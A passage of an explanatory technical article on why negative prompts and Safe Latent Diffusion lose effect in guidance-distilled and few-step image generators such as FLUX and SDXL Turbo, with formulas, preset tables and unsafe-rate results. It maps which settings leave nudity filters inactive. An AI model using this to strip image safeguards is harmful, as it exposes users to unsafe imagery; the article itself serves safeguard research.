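# Safety guidance in guidance-distilled and few-step image generators

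## How guidance works and how distillation absorbs it

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, while a written prompt steers the result. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are well-known open families of such models. Because the picture forms gradually, developers can intervene along the way, and many safety measures push the model's prediction at every step away from nudity, gore or whatever else the developer wants to exclude. Several of these measures build on classifier-free guidance (CFG), the standard technique for making the models follow a prompt closely. Since 2023 developers have also released fast versions that need one to four steps instead of dozens and have guidance trained into their weights, which leaves far less opportunity to intervene.

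### Denoising and velocity

To train a diffusion model, developers mix images with Gaussian noise in varying proportions and teach a neural network to undo the mixing. Most current models work on a latent, a compressed version of the image that a separate decoder turns back into pixels. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) use a formulation known as flow matching or rectified flow, in which the noisy latent lies on a straight line between image and noise:

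z_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

Here x₀ is the clean latent, x₁ is pure noise, and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (noise). The slope of that line, x₁ − x₀, is the velocity, and the network v(z, c, t) learns to predict it from the noisy latent z, the prompt c and the noise level t. With this sign the velocity points from image to noise, so the sampler subtracts it. To get from noise level t down to a lower level s, it computes

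z_s = z_t − (t − s) · v(z_t, c, t)

A single step from t = 1 to s = 0 would be enough if the prediction were exact, but it can't be, because a patch of pure noise is compatible with a vast number of images. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that where many training lines cross, the network can do no better than predict the average of their directions. The learned paths therefore bend even though every training line was straight. A sampler that takes one long step follows the average and produces a blurry image. A sampler that takes a short step gets a less ambiguous latent, runs the network again and corrects its direction. The original denoising diffusion model of 2020 used 1,000 steps. Better numerical solvers brought this down to tens, but Mao and colleagues note that ordinary samplers degrade visibly with fewer than ten.

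Older models, including the first Stable Diffusion releases, predict the noise in the latent rather than a velocity. The guidance formula has the same form for both predictions.

### Classifier-free guidance

A model that simply follows its prompted prediction tends to follow the prompt loosely. CFG fixes this by running the network twice at every step, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerating the difference:

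v_CFG = v(z, ∅, t) + ω · [v(z, c, t) − v(z, ∅, t)]

The number ω is the guidance scale. At ω = 0 the prompt has no effect, at ω = 1 the result is the prompted prediction, and above 1 the formula extrapolates past that prediction. For example, if one coordinate of the velocity is 2 without the prompt and 3 with it, a scale of 3.5 gives 5.5. Higher scales make images follow the prompt more closely but usually make them less varied.

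*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula from Bayes' rule. The aim is to sample from a distribution proportional to p(z) · p(c | z)^ω, in which the image's fit to the prompt counts ω times. After taking logarithms and differentiating, the slope of this distribution's log-density is the slope of log p(z) plus ω times the slope of log p(c | z). An earlier method, classifier guidance, obtained the second slope from a separate classifier trained on noisy images. Bayes' rule makes the classifier unnecessary, because the slope of log p(c | z) equals the slope of log p(z | c) minus the slope of log p(z), and a diffusion model can estimate both.

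Ho and Salimans describe the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). One network learns to make both conditional and unconditional predictions because the condition is sometimes replaced with a null token during training. Lai and colleagues report that this is typically done 10% of the time. The guidance scale is not used in training, so a user can choose it for each image.

A negative prompt takes the place of the empty one. Write c⁻ for text naming what should not appear, and the formula becomes

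v = v(z, c⁻, t) + ω · [v(z, c, t) − v(z, c⁻, t)]

After collecting terms, the wanted prompt has weight ω and the unwanted prompt c⁻ has weight 1 − ω. At a scale of 3.5, these weights are 3.5 and −2.5, so sampling moves away from c⁻ at every step. At a scale of 1, the weight on c⁻ is zero, which is why negative prompts do nothing in a model that runs without CFG.

Papers define the guidance scale differently. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) starts from the positive prediction and adds φ times the difference, so φ equals ω − 1, and φ = 0 means no extrapolation. A scale of 4 in one paper may therefore be equivalent to a scale of 5 in another.

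### Guidance distillation

CFG doubles the computation at every step because it runs the model twice. In *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022) removed the second pass by training a student model to reproduce the teacher's combined output. During training, they drew a guidance weight at random from a range, computed the teacher's guided prediction at that weight, and minimised the squared distance between the student's prediction and the teacher's. The student receives the weight as an extra input, much as it receives the noise level, so it needs only one pass per step and the user can still adjust the guidance. For Stable Diffusion, this stage took 3,000 gradient updates.

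Keeping the guidance weight adjustable caused almost no loss of image quality in their tests. On small ImageNet pictures, after further training to cut the number of steps, a four-step student that accepted a range of weights reached an FID of 2.17 at a scale of 1.3. (FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures the difference between the feature statistics of generated and real images; lower is better.) A four-step student trained only for that scale reached 2.34, and the teacher reached 2.36 with 1,024 steps of two passes each. Distillation therefore doesn't in itself force a model to fix its guidance strength. However, the student does lose the input for a second prompt, since it takes one prompt and a guidance weight.

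FLUX.1 [dev] is the best-known model of this kind. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) describes it as a guidance-distilled version of the closed FLUX.1 [pro] that computes v(z, c, t, ω) in a single pass, with the guidance scale ω as an input. It still samples in 50 steps by default, so a method that acts on the model once per step can still act 50 times, but it can no longer work by supplying a different second prompt.

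### Few-step distillation

Few-step distillation trains the sampler to take fewer, longer steps. Meng and colleagues did this in a separate stage, using progressive distillation. Each round halves the step count by training a student to cover in one step what its teacher covers in two, and the student then becomes the teacher for the next round. Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, objected that such methods only get down to four to eight steps and that their four-step samples often look blurry.

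Their alternative, ADD, trains the student with signals from a discriminator and a teacher. The student starts from the weights of a pretrained diffusion model and learns to turn a noised real image into a clean one in a single step. The discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the student's outputs from real images, penalises outputs that look fake. The frozen teacher receives the student's output with fresh noise added and denoises it, and the student must match the result. In the ablations, a small student trained with the discriminator alone reached an FID of 20.8, and adding the teacher's signal improved it to 20.6. With the teacher's signal alone, training failed, giving an FID of 315.6. The teacher had a clearer effect on the CLIP score, which uses the image-and-text model CLIP to rate how well a picture fits its prompt. Adding the teacher's signal raised that score from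 0.315 to between 0.319 and 0.327, depending on the weighting. An ADD student therefore copies its teacher much less than the word "distillation" suggests. SDXL Turbo came out of this work, and Ziv and Sharif also list SD3.5 Turbo as an ADD model.

Latent adversarial diffusion distillation (LADD), described in *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Boesel and colleagues, 2024), moves adversarial training into latent space and replaces real photographs with images the teacher generates at one constant CFG value. The discriminator uses the teacher's own internal features, and the student learns to produce latents that it can't distinguish from the teacher's guided output. Guidance therefore enters through the training set. The method uses synthetic images because they match their prompts more closely. Photographs in the COCO dataset average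 a CLIP score of 0.29 against their captions, while Stable Diffusion 3 reaches 0.35 on the same captions. With synthetic data, also training the student to match the teacher's denoised output brought no further gain. The resulting model, SD3-Turbo, runs four steps without CFG. One reason not to add CFG back, according to the paper, is that it oversaturates the image in a single step, which only later steps can correct.

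Ziv and Sharif call the effect of both methods guidance "bake-in", because the student imitates a guided teacher and then samples without any external guidance. SDXL Turbo, SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell], which its maker trained with LADD, have therefore undergone both changes at once, which is probably why people so often treat the two changes as one.

Consistency distillation uses no discriminator in its basic form. The student learns to send every point on one of the teacher's sampling paths to the same clean endpoint, by making its answers at neighbouring points agree. The general version of this idea is a flow map, a network that jumps from any noise level to any other. A close relative for flow-matching models is shortcut distillation, in the form that Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch*, call SCFM. Take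 two consecutive steps of lengths d₁ and d₂. The student's single velocity for the whole stretch should equal their weighted average:

target = [d₁ · v(z at the start) + d₂ · v(z after the first step)] / (d₁ + d₂)

For part of each training batch, the frozen teacher supplies the two velocities. For the rest, a slowly updated average of the student's own past weights supplies them, which lets the steps keep lengthening without separate rounds. Cai and colleagues train only a LoRA, a small removable addition to the frozen weights. They produced a three-step FLUX model in under a day on one A100 processor, and a version trained on ten text–image pairs still performed competitively.

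Their timings also suggest that distillation can reduce the number of steps without removing the second pass that CFG requires. SD3.5 Large takes 15.14 seconds for 32 steps, or about 0.47 seconds per step. For four steps, the SCFM student takes 1.81 seconds, or about 0.45 per step, and SD3.5 Turbo takes 0.94 seconds, or about 0.24 per step. Turbo's time per step is about half that of SD3.5 Large, as expected of a model that has dropped the second pass. The SCFM student's is nearly the same as SD3.5 Large's, so it presumably still runs CFG. Its four-step images were no worse than Turbo's by FID (23.07 against 24.98).

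### Current models and their controls

Makers document these controls unevenly. Stability AI's *SDXL-Turbo Model Card* states that the model uses neither a guidance scale nor a negative prompt. For FLUX.1 [schnell], Black Forest Labs publishes sample code with the scale at 0.0 and does not mention negative prompts. The sample code in its *FLUX.1 dev* card sets a scale of 3.5 and passes no negative prompt. The 0.0 setting for schnell switches guidance off and does not mean ω = 0, which would discard the prompt.

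The newer FLUX.2 does not support negative prompts, according to Black Forest Labs' *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?* (2025). The company advises users to describe what they want, such as an empty street instead of "no people". This is reasonable advice for cooperative users, but it doesn't help an operator who used to attach a hidden negative prompt to requests from users who wanted unsafe images.

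FLUX.2 [klein], the fast branch of the family, comes in distilled and undistilled versions. According to ComfyUI's *FLUX.2 [klein]* guide, the distilled 4B model takes about 1.2 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, and the undistilled base takes about 17. The base gives more varied output, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* card. The sample settings for the base, which FriendliAI's *Using with Diffusers* page reproduces, are 50 steps at a guidance scale of 4.0, while Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein 4B* card lists four steps at 1.0 for the distilled model. An undistilled model running at 4.0 must be computing a second prediction, so for the base model the family-wide "no" looks like a limit of the supported interface, not of the weights.

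NVIDIA's Qwen-Image-Flash, released in 2026, has a guidance scale of 4.0 built in. According to the notes to *Qwen Image Flash bf16*, a community conversion, turning CFG back on applies guidance twice and doubles the computation. The model denoises in four unequal steps, with the noise level going from 1.0 to 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and then 0, so half of the denoising happens in the last step. In *FLUX.2 klein-4B*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and distill klein to a single step.

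| Model | Steps | Guidance scale | Negative prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 | Adjustable, default 3.5 | Possible through CFG | Ziv and Sharif |
| SD3.5 Turbo | 4 | Baked in | No place without CFG | Ziv and Sharif |
| SDXL Turbo | 1–4 | Not used | Maker: not used | Stability AI |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 50 | Adjustable input, default 3.5 | None in maker's sample code | Black Forest Labs |
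| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 1–4 | Off | Maker does not mention it | Black Forest Labs |
| FLUX SCFM (research model) | 4 | Adjustable input, 4.5–6 advised | No place in a single pass | Ziv and Sharif |
| FLUX.2 (family) | Varies | Varies | Maker: not supported | Black Forest Labs |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B base | 50 | Adjustable, 4.0 in sample code | As for the family | FriendliAI |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B distilled | 4 | 1.0, no extrapolation | As for the family | Black Forest Labs |
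| Qwen-Image-Flash | 4 | Baked in at 4.0 | No place without CFG | *Qwen Image Flash bf16* |

Where the table has "possible" or "no place", the entry follows from how the model samples and not from a statement by its maker.

### Prompts, detectors and quality scores

Safety studies of these models usually give them risky prompts and measure the unsafe rate, the share of images that an automated detector flags. I2P is the most widely used prompt set, but Ziv and Sharif found it not explicit enough to test for nudity, so they drew 1,000 random prompts from the NSFW-56k collection to make NSFW-1k. NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score, so its unsafe rate depends on the confidence threshold (0.2 by default) and on which body parts count. Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, covers a broader range of disturbing content, including violence. To measure the quality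 of harmless images, studies report FID or HPSv2, a score trained on human preferences between images made for the same prompt, where higher is better.

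## Why negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion stop working

A negative prompt needs a second prediction from the model at every step, and enough steps for the guidance to take effect. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which applies the same idea to unsafe content, needs a third prediction. Distilled models fail to meet these requirements in several ways, and fixing one problem may not fix the others.

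### Safe Latent Diffusion step by step

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, reasoned that a model trained on unfiltered web images has already learned what unsafe content looks like, so sampling can steer away from it without retraining. At every step they run the network three times on the same noisy latent: with the empty prompt, with the user's prompt, and with a fixed list of twenty terms to avoid, among them "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "weapons". Call the three noise predictions ε_∅, ε_p and ε_S. SLD combines them as

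ε_SLD = ε_∅ + ω · (ε_p − ε_∅ − γ), with γ = μ · (ε_S − ε_∅)

Without γ this is plain CFG. The difference ε_S − ε_∅ is the direction in which the unsafe text pulls the image, and μ sets how much of it to subtract. SLD computes μ separately for each element of the latent:

μ = min(1, s_S · |ε_p − ε_S|) where ε_p − ε_S < λ, and 0 elsewhere

The threshold λ determines how many elements the correction affects, and the safety scale s_S determines how strongly it affects them. (The published equation has "max" where this one has "min", but the accompanying text describes a factor clipped at 1, which only "min" gives.) The recommended safety scales run from 100 to 3,000. At 1,000, a difference of 0.001 between the two predictions reaches the cap, so μ works almost like an on/off switch for each element of the latent.

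Two further parts depend on time. During a warm-up of δ steps SLD computes γ but doesn't apply it, so that the composition can form first. Momentum then strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way:

γ_t = μ · (ε_S − ε_∅) + s_m · ν_t, and ν_{t+1} = β_m · ν_t + (1 − β_m) · γ_t

The running average ν starts at zero and builds up during the warm-up. There are four presets, and the last two columns of the table follow from their warm-up lengths.

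| Preset | Warm-up δ | Safety scale s_S | Threshold λ | Momentum s_m, β_m | I2P unsafe rate | Active steps out of 50 | Active steps out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0, none | 29% | 35 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3, 0.4 | 19% | 40 | 0 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5, 0.7 | 13% | 43 | 0 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.7 | 9% | 50 | 4 |

The unsafe rates come from the original 2023 test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The unprotected model's unsafe rate was 39%, and putting the unsafe terms in an ordinary negative prompt lowered it to 18%. SLD's Max setting lowered it to 9%, which may be mostly false alarms, since the detectors' false-positive rate was about as high. FID on harmless captions worsened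 from 14.43 to 18.76 under Max, although over 60% of human judgements rated the SLD images as good as the originals or better.

### The warm-up is longer than the whole run

On a model that takes one to four steps, three of the four Safe Latent Diffusion presets have no effect. Turning on the Strong preset for a four-step model would require extra predictions but produce the same image as leaving it off.

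One fix is to shorten the warm-up in proportion to the number of steps. Seven to fifteen steps out of 50 correspond to roughly half a step to one step out of four, which would leave about three steps for the correction. But momentum would still have little time to build. If the raw correction μ · (ε_S − ε_∅) stays constant, momentum with the Max settings eventually doubles it, but over the first four steps the correction with momentum is only 1, 1.15, 1.28 and 1.39 times the raw value. With a single step, there is no momentum, and any warm-up removes the safeguard.

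Setting the warm-up to zero also has a drawback. Schramowski and colleagues recommend at least a few warm-up steps because a strong early correction can change the whole picture, and they note that the Max preset often behaves much like a plain negative prompt. The shortage of steps is a problem only for few-step models. FLUX.1 [dev] runs 50 steps by default, which is plenty for every preset.

### What cancels at guidance scale 1

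Distilled models usually run without external CFG (ω = 1), which gives an ordinary negative prompt zero weight. This is true for any number of steps, so the negative prompt has no effect in a 50-step run of FLUX.1 [dev] or a one-step run of SDXL Turbo.

Unlike standard negative prompting, SLD keeps its safety term at ω = 1, where its formula reduces to ε_p − γ. TraSCE, a variant of negative prompting from *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024), also keeps a term for the unwanted text. It starts from the empty-prompt prediction and adds ω times the difference between the wanted and unwanted predictions, so the unwanted prediction has weight −ω instead of 1 − ω. At ω = 1, this weight is −1 instead of 0.

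At guidance scale 1, the negative prompt's term cancels out, so standard negative prompts have no effect. This does not rule out every correction that combines several predictions. A distilled model takes one prompt per pass, but an operator can still run it three times per step with different prompts, including an empty one. The predictions may not be good enough to subtract, though, because a student trained only on non-empty prompts during distillation may have lost some of its teacher's ability to handle the empty one.

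### Adding CFG applies guidance twice

The natural response is to turn CFG back on. On a student with baked-in guidance this multiplies the two scales. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Phased Consistency Models*, derived the effect for consistency-distilled students. Suppose the student has learned to return the teacher's guided prediction at scale w, and a user adds external CFG at scale w′ with a negative prompt. Substituting one formula into the other gives these weights on the teacher's original predictions:

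- user's prompt: w · w′
- negative prompt: −w · (w′ − 1)
- empty prompt: −(w − 1)

The prompt therefore has a weight of w · w′, which overexposes the image. In ordinary CFG at that combined scale, the negative prompt would have a weight of −(w · w′ − 1). Here part of that weight goes to the empty prompt, so the negative prompt pushes the image away from the unwanted content less strongly than the overexposure would suggest. Wang and colleagues call the negative prompt "diluted".

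Suppose two numbers describe an update, the first measuring how far it pushes the image towards beach scenery and the second how far it pushes towards nudity. The empty prompt gives (0, 0). The user's prompt, "a woman on a beach", gives (1, 0.5), because beach scenery and nudity tend to appear together in the training images. The negative prompt, "nudity", gives (0, 1). Real latents don't separate the two concepts so neatly, but the arithmetic is the same.

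| Sampling method | Weight on prompt | Weight on negative prompt | Weight on empty prompt | Beach | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled model, CFG at 4, no negative prompt | 4 | 0 | −3 | 4 | 2 |
| Undistilled model, CFG at 4, negative prompt | 4 | −3 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Undistilled model, scale 1, negative prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Student with scale 4 baked in, no external CFG | 4 | 0 | −3 | 4 | 2 |
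| Same student, external CFG at 1.5, negative prompt | 6 | −2 | −3 | 6 | 1 |
| Same student, external CFG at 2, negative prompt | 8 | −4 | −3 | 8 | 0 |

On the undistilled model, the negative prompt reduces the push towards nudity from 2 to −1 and leaves the beach at 4. On the student, an external scale of 1.5 raises the beach to 6 while the push towards nudity is still positive, whereas ordinary CFG at a scale of 6 would have given the same beach strength with a nudity push of −2. The student's push towards nudity reaches zero only at an external scale of 2, where the beach is at twice its intended strength.

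The calculation assumes that the student matches its teacher's guided output for every text input. Students trained with ADD match their teacher much less closely, so for SDXL Turbo or SD3.5 Turbo the calculation gives the direction of the problem but not its size.

Latent consistency models (LCMs), introduced in *Latent Consistency Models* (2023), are fast versions of Stable Diffusion. Their training distills the guided path directly, because Stable Diffusion typically needs a guidance scale above 6 for good results. Wang and colleagues found that LCMs accept external guidance scales only between 1 and 2, compared with 2 to 15 for the original models, and that LCMs still draw black dogs when the negative prompt is "black dog".

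Wang and colleagues also trained a consistency model without CFG in the distillation, splitting the sampling path into segments to preserve quality. This model worked with larger CFG scales. In a test with 100 pairs of prompts and negative prompts, ten images each, the negative prompt affected its images much more than an LCM's. They report the model's image quality only at four or more steps, and the model differs from an LCM in other ways too. Still, the result suggests that double guidance explains much of the LCM failure, and that using few steps doesn't by itself make negative prompts useless.

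Double guidance can also affect many-step models. If a user leaves the built-in scale of FLUX.1 [dev] at 3.5 and adds external CFG at 2, the effective guidance scale is about 7. Because the built-in scale is an input to the model, setting it to 1 should in principle remove the built-in guidance, so that only external CFG applies, provided the model was trained on scales near 1.

### After one coarse step the two predictions are different pictures

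A student could have no baked-in guidance at all and still run into trouble if its steps are long enough. *Normalized Attention Guidance* rewrites CFG in terms of the clean image that each prediction implies:

x₀ = x₀⁺ + φ · (x₀⁺ − x₀⁻)

Here x₀⁺ is the image implied by the wanted prompt, x₀⁻ is the image implied by the negative prompt, and φ equals ω − 1. A many-step sampler makes both predictions from the same latent, takes a small step, and repeats from the new latent, so the differences between the predictions stay small and mostly reflect the prompts. In a one-step model, each prediction is a finished image. If the wanted prompt gives a woman in a garden and the negative prompt gives a man in an office, subtracting the second image from the first subtracts the office walls as well as the man, and the result contains ghostly pieces of both images.

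Adversarial training probably makes this worse, because the discriminator pushes the student to produce sharp detail in its first prediction. An undistilled model's first predictions are blurry, so two of them are fairly similar.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts*. They generated 100 images per model from a small set of prompt pairs, such as "A photo of a person" with the negative prompt "male", and counted how many images left out the unwanted feature.

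| Model | Steps | No negative prompt | Negative prompt through CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 4 | 23% | 30% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| SDXL-LCM | 4 | 43% | 14% |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 4 | 27% | 25% |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 1 | 25% | 0% |

With one step, CFG gave worse results than using no negative prompt, and the unwanted feature appeared in every image. Blending predicts this, because the output contains part of the picture drawn from the negative prompt. The four-step results are less clear. With 100 images, the difference between 23% and 30% could be chance, but the drop from 43% to 14% for SDXL-LCM is very unlikely to be. Because LCMs also have guidance built in, double guidance may explain that drop as much as diverging predictions do.

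*VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) shows the combination on a current model, SD3.5 Large Turbo. Guo and Du forced CFG on it at a scale of 2.8 with four steps, asking for a Canadian winter landscape and putting "lake" in the negative prompt. The lake stayed, and the background trees were badly oversaturated. This is a single picture, but both faults match the analysis above. If Turbo had absorbed guidance at 3.5, the default for SD3.5 Large, the landscape prompt would have had a weight of almost ten.

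Three later methods, NASA, NAG and VSF, avoid subtracting finished predictions by applying the negative prompt inside the network's attention layers.

### Negative prompts act late

Even in an undistilled model with ordinary CFG, a negative prompt takes several steps to start working properly. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and recorded its cross-attention maps, which indicate where each word influences the image. The word "glasses" attended to the woman's face within the first four steps when it was in the positive prompt, but not until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt.

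The delay occurs because CFG runs the network separately on the two prompts, which affect each other only through the latent that results from each subtraction. Until the positive prompt has produced a face, the pass for "glasses" has nothing to attach the glasses to. Ban and colleagues measured this for ten prompt pairs and ten random seeds by comparing the strength of attention to the negative word with attention to the related positive word. The ratio peaked at the fifth step for nouns and levelled off around the tenth for adjectives such as "ugly".

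Successes and failures also differed in timing. In one pair of examples, the negative prompt removed a potted plant when its attention reached the area where the plant was forming between steps 4 and 7. When it reached that area only at step 8, the plant was almost complete and only a few details changed.

Applying the negative prompt earlier doesn't solve the problem either. When Ban and colleagues applied the negative prompt "glasses" only during the first three steps, glasses appeared in an image that had none without the negative prompt. Subtracting an object's shape from a plain background leaves an outline, which the model then tends to turn into the object. This is another reason for SLD's warm-up, besides protecting the composition.

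Eight of 30 steps is a little over a quarter of the run, which a four-step model with evenly spaced steps covers in about one step. By that estimate, a negative prompt in a four-step model might not start working properly until the second step, after the first has already settled much of the image. A one-step model can apply negative guidance only in the early phase, when it can backfire. This conversion is rough because the study covered no distilled models, which may place objects faster than Stable Diffusion 2 does. The delay isn't a problem for FLUX.1 [dev] at its usual 50 steps. Having few steps also weakens safeguards that use a reward gradient, though for partly different reasons.

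### Negative guidance is still improving for many-step models

Fast models have lost negative guidance, but researchers have kept improving it for slow ones. Much of this work concerns how strong the guidance should be. In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) argue that a constant scale is wrong in principle, because the guidance should be strong when the image is close to the forbidden content and absent when it isn't. They estimate the probability p that the unwanted concept is present and multiply the guidance by p / (1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 0.01 and 9 at p = 0.9. The estimate starts low and accumulates evidence from step to step, so the method suits long runs, but a four-step sampler provides very little evidence.

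Jain and colleagues identified a weakness that matters more for safety. If a user's prompt leads to nearly the same prediction as the negative prompt, the difference between them is close to zero, and standard negative prompting returns the prediction for the unwanted content. It is therefore least effective against the prompts that most closely match that content. At every step, the two predictions were closer together for prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a collection that an algorithm optimised to get past safeguards, than for harmless prompts. TraSCE helps here because it starts from the prediction for the empty prompt and falls back on it when the difference vanishes.

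*Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) estimates at each step how far the current prediction has moved from the prediction for the empty prompt and how close it is to the one for the unwanted concept. It subtracts a correction only if the combined score passes a threshold, and makes the correction just large enough to bring the score back to the threshold (in practice, the correction is then scaled up somewhat). On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps, across six sets of adversarial nudity prompts, unsafe rates were 66% to 95% for the unprotected model, 51% to 89% for SLD's Max preset, and 1% to 16% for Concept Removal Guidance. SLD's 9% on I2P is therefore a poor guide to how it performs against determined users, even on the model it was designed for.

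*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a controller to an existing safeguard. At each step, the controller compares the evidence for unsafe content with the risk of damaging the rest of the image, then suppresses the unsafe content strongly or cautiously, or leaves the original safeguard unchanged. Adding it to SLD on the same model, again with 50 steps, reduced the unsafe rate on the adversarial MMA-Diffusion prompts from 88% to 17% and improved FID on harmless captions from 36.47 to 32.68. The controller also works with SAFREE, a safeguard that filters the text embedding.

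Most of these methods don't need CFG's extrapolation. Writing ε_n for the prediction from the negative text:

| Method | Update at each step | Predictions per step | Negative term at scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard negative prompt | ε_n + ω · (ε_p − ε_n) | 2 | Cancels |
| SLD | ε_∅ + ω · (ε_p − ε_∅ − γ) | 3 | Remains |
| TraSCE | ε_∅ + ω · (ε_p − ε_n) | 3 | Remains |
| Concept Removal Guidance | ε_p − weight · (ε_n − ε_∅) | 3 | Remains; the formula has no ω |
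| Decoupled Safety Control on SLD | SLD's update plus a correction | 3 | Remains, as in SLD |

An operator could therefore try the last four on FLUX.1 [dev] without adding CFG, though each step would take three passes. The published tests of the two 2026 methods used undistilled models, namely Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3 for both, plus SDXL for Concept Removal Guidance. On a one-step student, ε_n − ε_∅ would still be the difference between two finished pictures, whatever weight the method gave it.

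## The case for keeping guidance outside the weights

Developers can use few-step sampling without dropping the second pass. The SD3.5 timings by Cai and colleagues suggest that most of the speedup comes from taking fewer steps. On this view, the loss of negative prompts is a design choice. Developers could distil in a way that leaves guidance adjustable, and users of existing models could run the second pass themselves.

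The papers and model cards behind these proposals report image quality, fit to the prompt and human preference. None reports how often the model produces unsafe images, so the safety case for each proposal is inferred from how the model samples.

### True CFG on FLUX.1 [dev]

Users call the second pass "true CFG" to distinguish it from the guidance scale that FLUX.1 [dev] takes as an input. In September, linoytsaban (2024) contributed a pipeline for it to Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running diffusion models, borrowing the idea from the FLUX version of PuLID, an image-personalisation tool. The pipeline runs ordinary CFG with a negative prompt on top of the model's built-in guidance. The example prompt is for a watercolour unicorn, with "pink" as the negative prompt, a true CFG scale of 1.5 and the built-in scale still at 3.5.

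At two passes per step, a 50-step image takes 100 passes. Operators with spare GPUs can run each step's two passes at the same time on separate GPUs, as vLLM's *CFG-Parallel* guide describes. This shortens the wait but still uses twice the computation.

The external scale has to stay modest because it multiplies the built-in one. With an external (true CFG) scale of 1.5 and a built-in scale of 3.5, the user's prompt gets a weight of 5.25 and the negative prompt a weight of −1.75. In the earlier beach example, the built-in scale alone pushes 3.5 towards beach scenery and 1.75 towards nudity. Adding true CFG at 1.5 changes these to 5.25 and about 0.9, so the push towards nudity halves but doesn't reverse. In theory, a built-in scale of 1 with true CFG at 3.5 works much better, because the same two passes then give 3.5 towards beach scenery and −0.75 towards nudity. This depends on FLUX.1 [dev]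 making usable predictions at a built-in scale of 1. The developer ostris, in the model card for *Flex.1-alpha*, recommends that setting for fine-tuning it, which is an encouraging sign.

The same trick is available for FLUX.2, although its maker says the family doesn't support negative prompts. DiffSynth-Studio, a third-party library, accepts a negative prompt for these models and turns CFG on when the user sets the scale above 1.

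### Checkpoints with the distillation trained out

Some developers have gone further and retrained the weights. The model card for nyanko7's *flux-dev-de-distill*, which jujutechnology's *Flux-dev-de-distill* reproduces, describes the training as a reversal of the guidance distillation of Meng and colleagues. The teacher is FLUX.1 [dev], and the student starts from the teacher's weights without the part that takes the guidance scale as input. Presumably the student's two-pass CFG result at a given scale is trained to match the teacher's single-pass result at that scale. Training covered scales from 1 to 4 and took about 12 hours on 150,000 photographs.

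The resulting model takes an ordinary negative prompt. InstantX, which converted it for Diffusers, found some loss of quality compared with FLUX.1 [dev]. InstantX's sample code runs 24 steps of two passes each at a guidance scale of 3.5. The total of 48 passes is about as many as FLUX.1 [dev] uses at its default settings.

Undoing few-step distillation takes more work. In *OpenFLUX.1*, ostris trained FLUX.1 [schnell] on images schnell had generated, to break down the step compression without adding new data. This took months and ten releases. The model now needs classic CFG, at a scale of about 3.5, and has lost the very fast sampling that was schnell's main attraction.

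Flex.1-alpha, a later model from the same line of work, is better evidence that building guidance into the weights is a choice. After retraining the network and pruning it to 8 billion parameters, ostris trained the component that reads the guidance scale separately from the rest of the weights. The model needs only one pass per step with this component on, and runs true CFG with it off. A single engineer working in spare time was therefore able to make guidance distillation optional, though not in a few-step model.

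Larger companies often release two sets of weights instead. Hugging Face's documentation lists Krea 2 as a base model with 28 steps and adjustable CFG, and as a distilled model with eight steps and guidance disabled. CFG takes two passes per step, so the base model needs 56 passes and the distilled model needs eight. FLUX.3 Image Klein also comes in base and step-distilled versions, according to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes*. An operator who wants negative prompts can use the base model, but loses most of the speed gained from distillation.

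### Distilling at scale 1

A developer who wants both speed and adjustable guidance can leave guidance out of the distillation and add it at sampling time. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models*. Their student follows its own sampling path and learns to match the teacher's position at each of the few noise levels it will use. They ran the teacher at a guidance scale of 1 because they had plotted its paths and found they grew more complicated as the scale rose. This choice also reduced the compute needed for training, since the teacher needed only one pass per step.

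They then sampled the student at a scale of 7.5 on 5,000 COCO captions. The guidance-distilled student in the table comes from Meng and colleagues. The numbers of passes follow from the sampling methods.

| Method | Steps | Passes | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled model, fast solver | 4 | 8 | 31.1 | 0.29 |
| Undistilled model, fast solver | 8 | 16 | 25.1 | 0.32 |
| Guidance-distilled student | 4 | 4 | 26.0 | 0.30 |
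| Guidance-distilled student | 8 | 8 | 26.9 | 0.30 |
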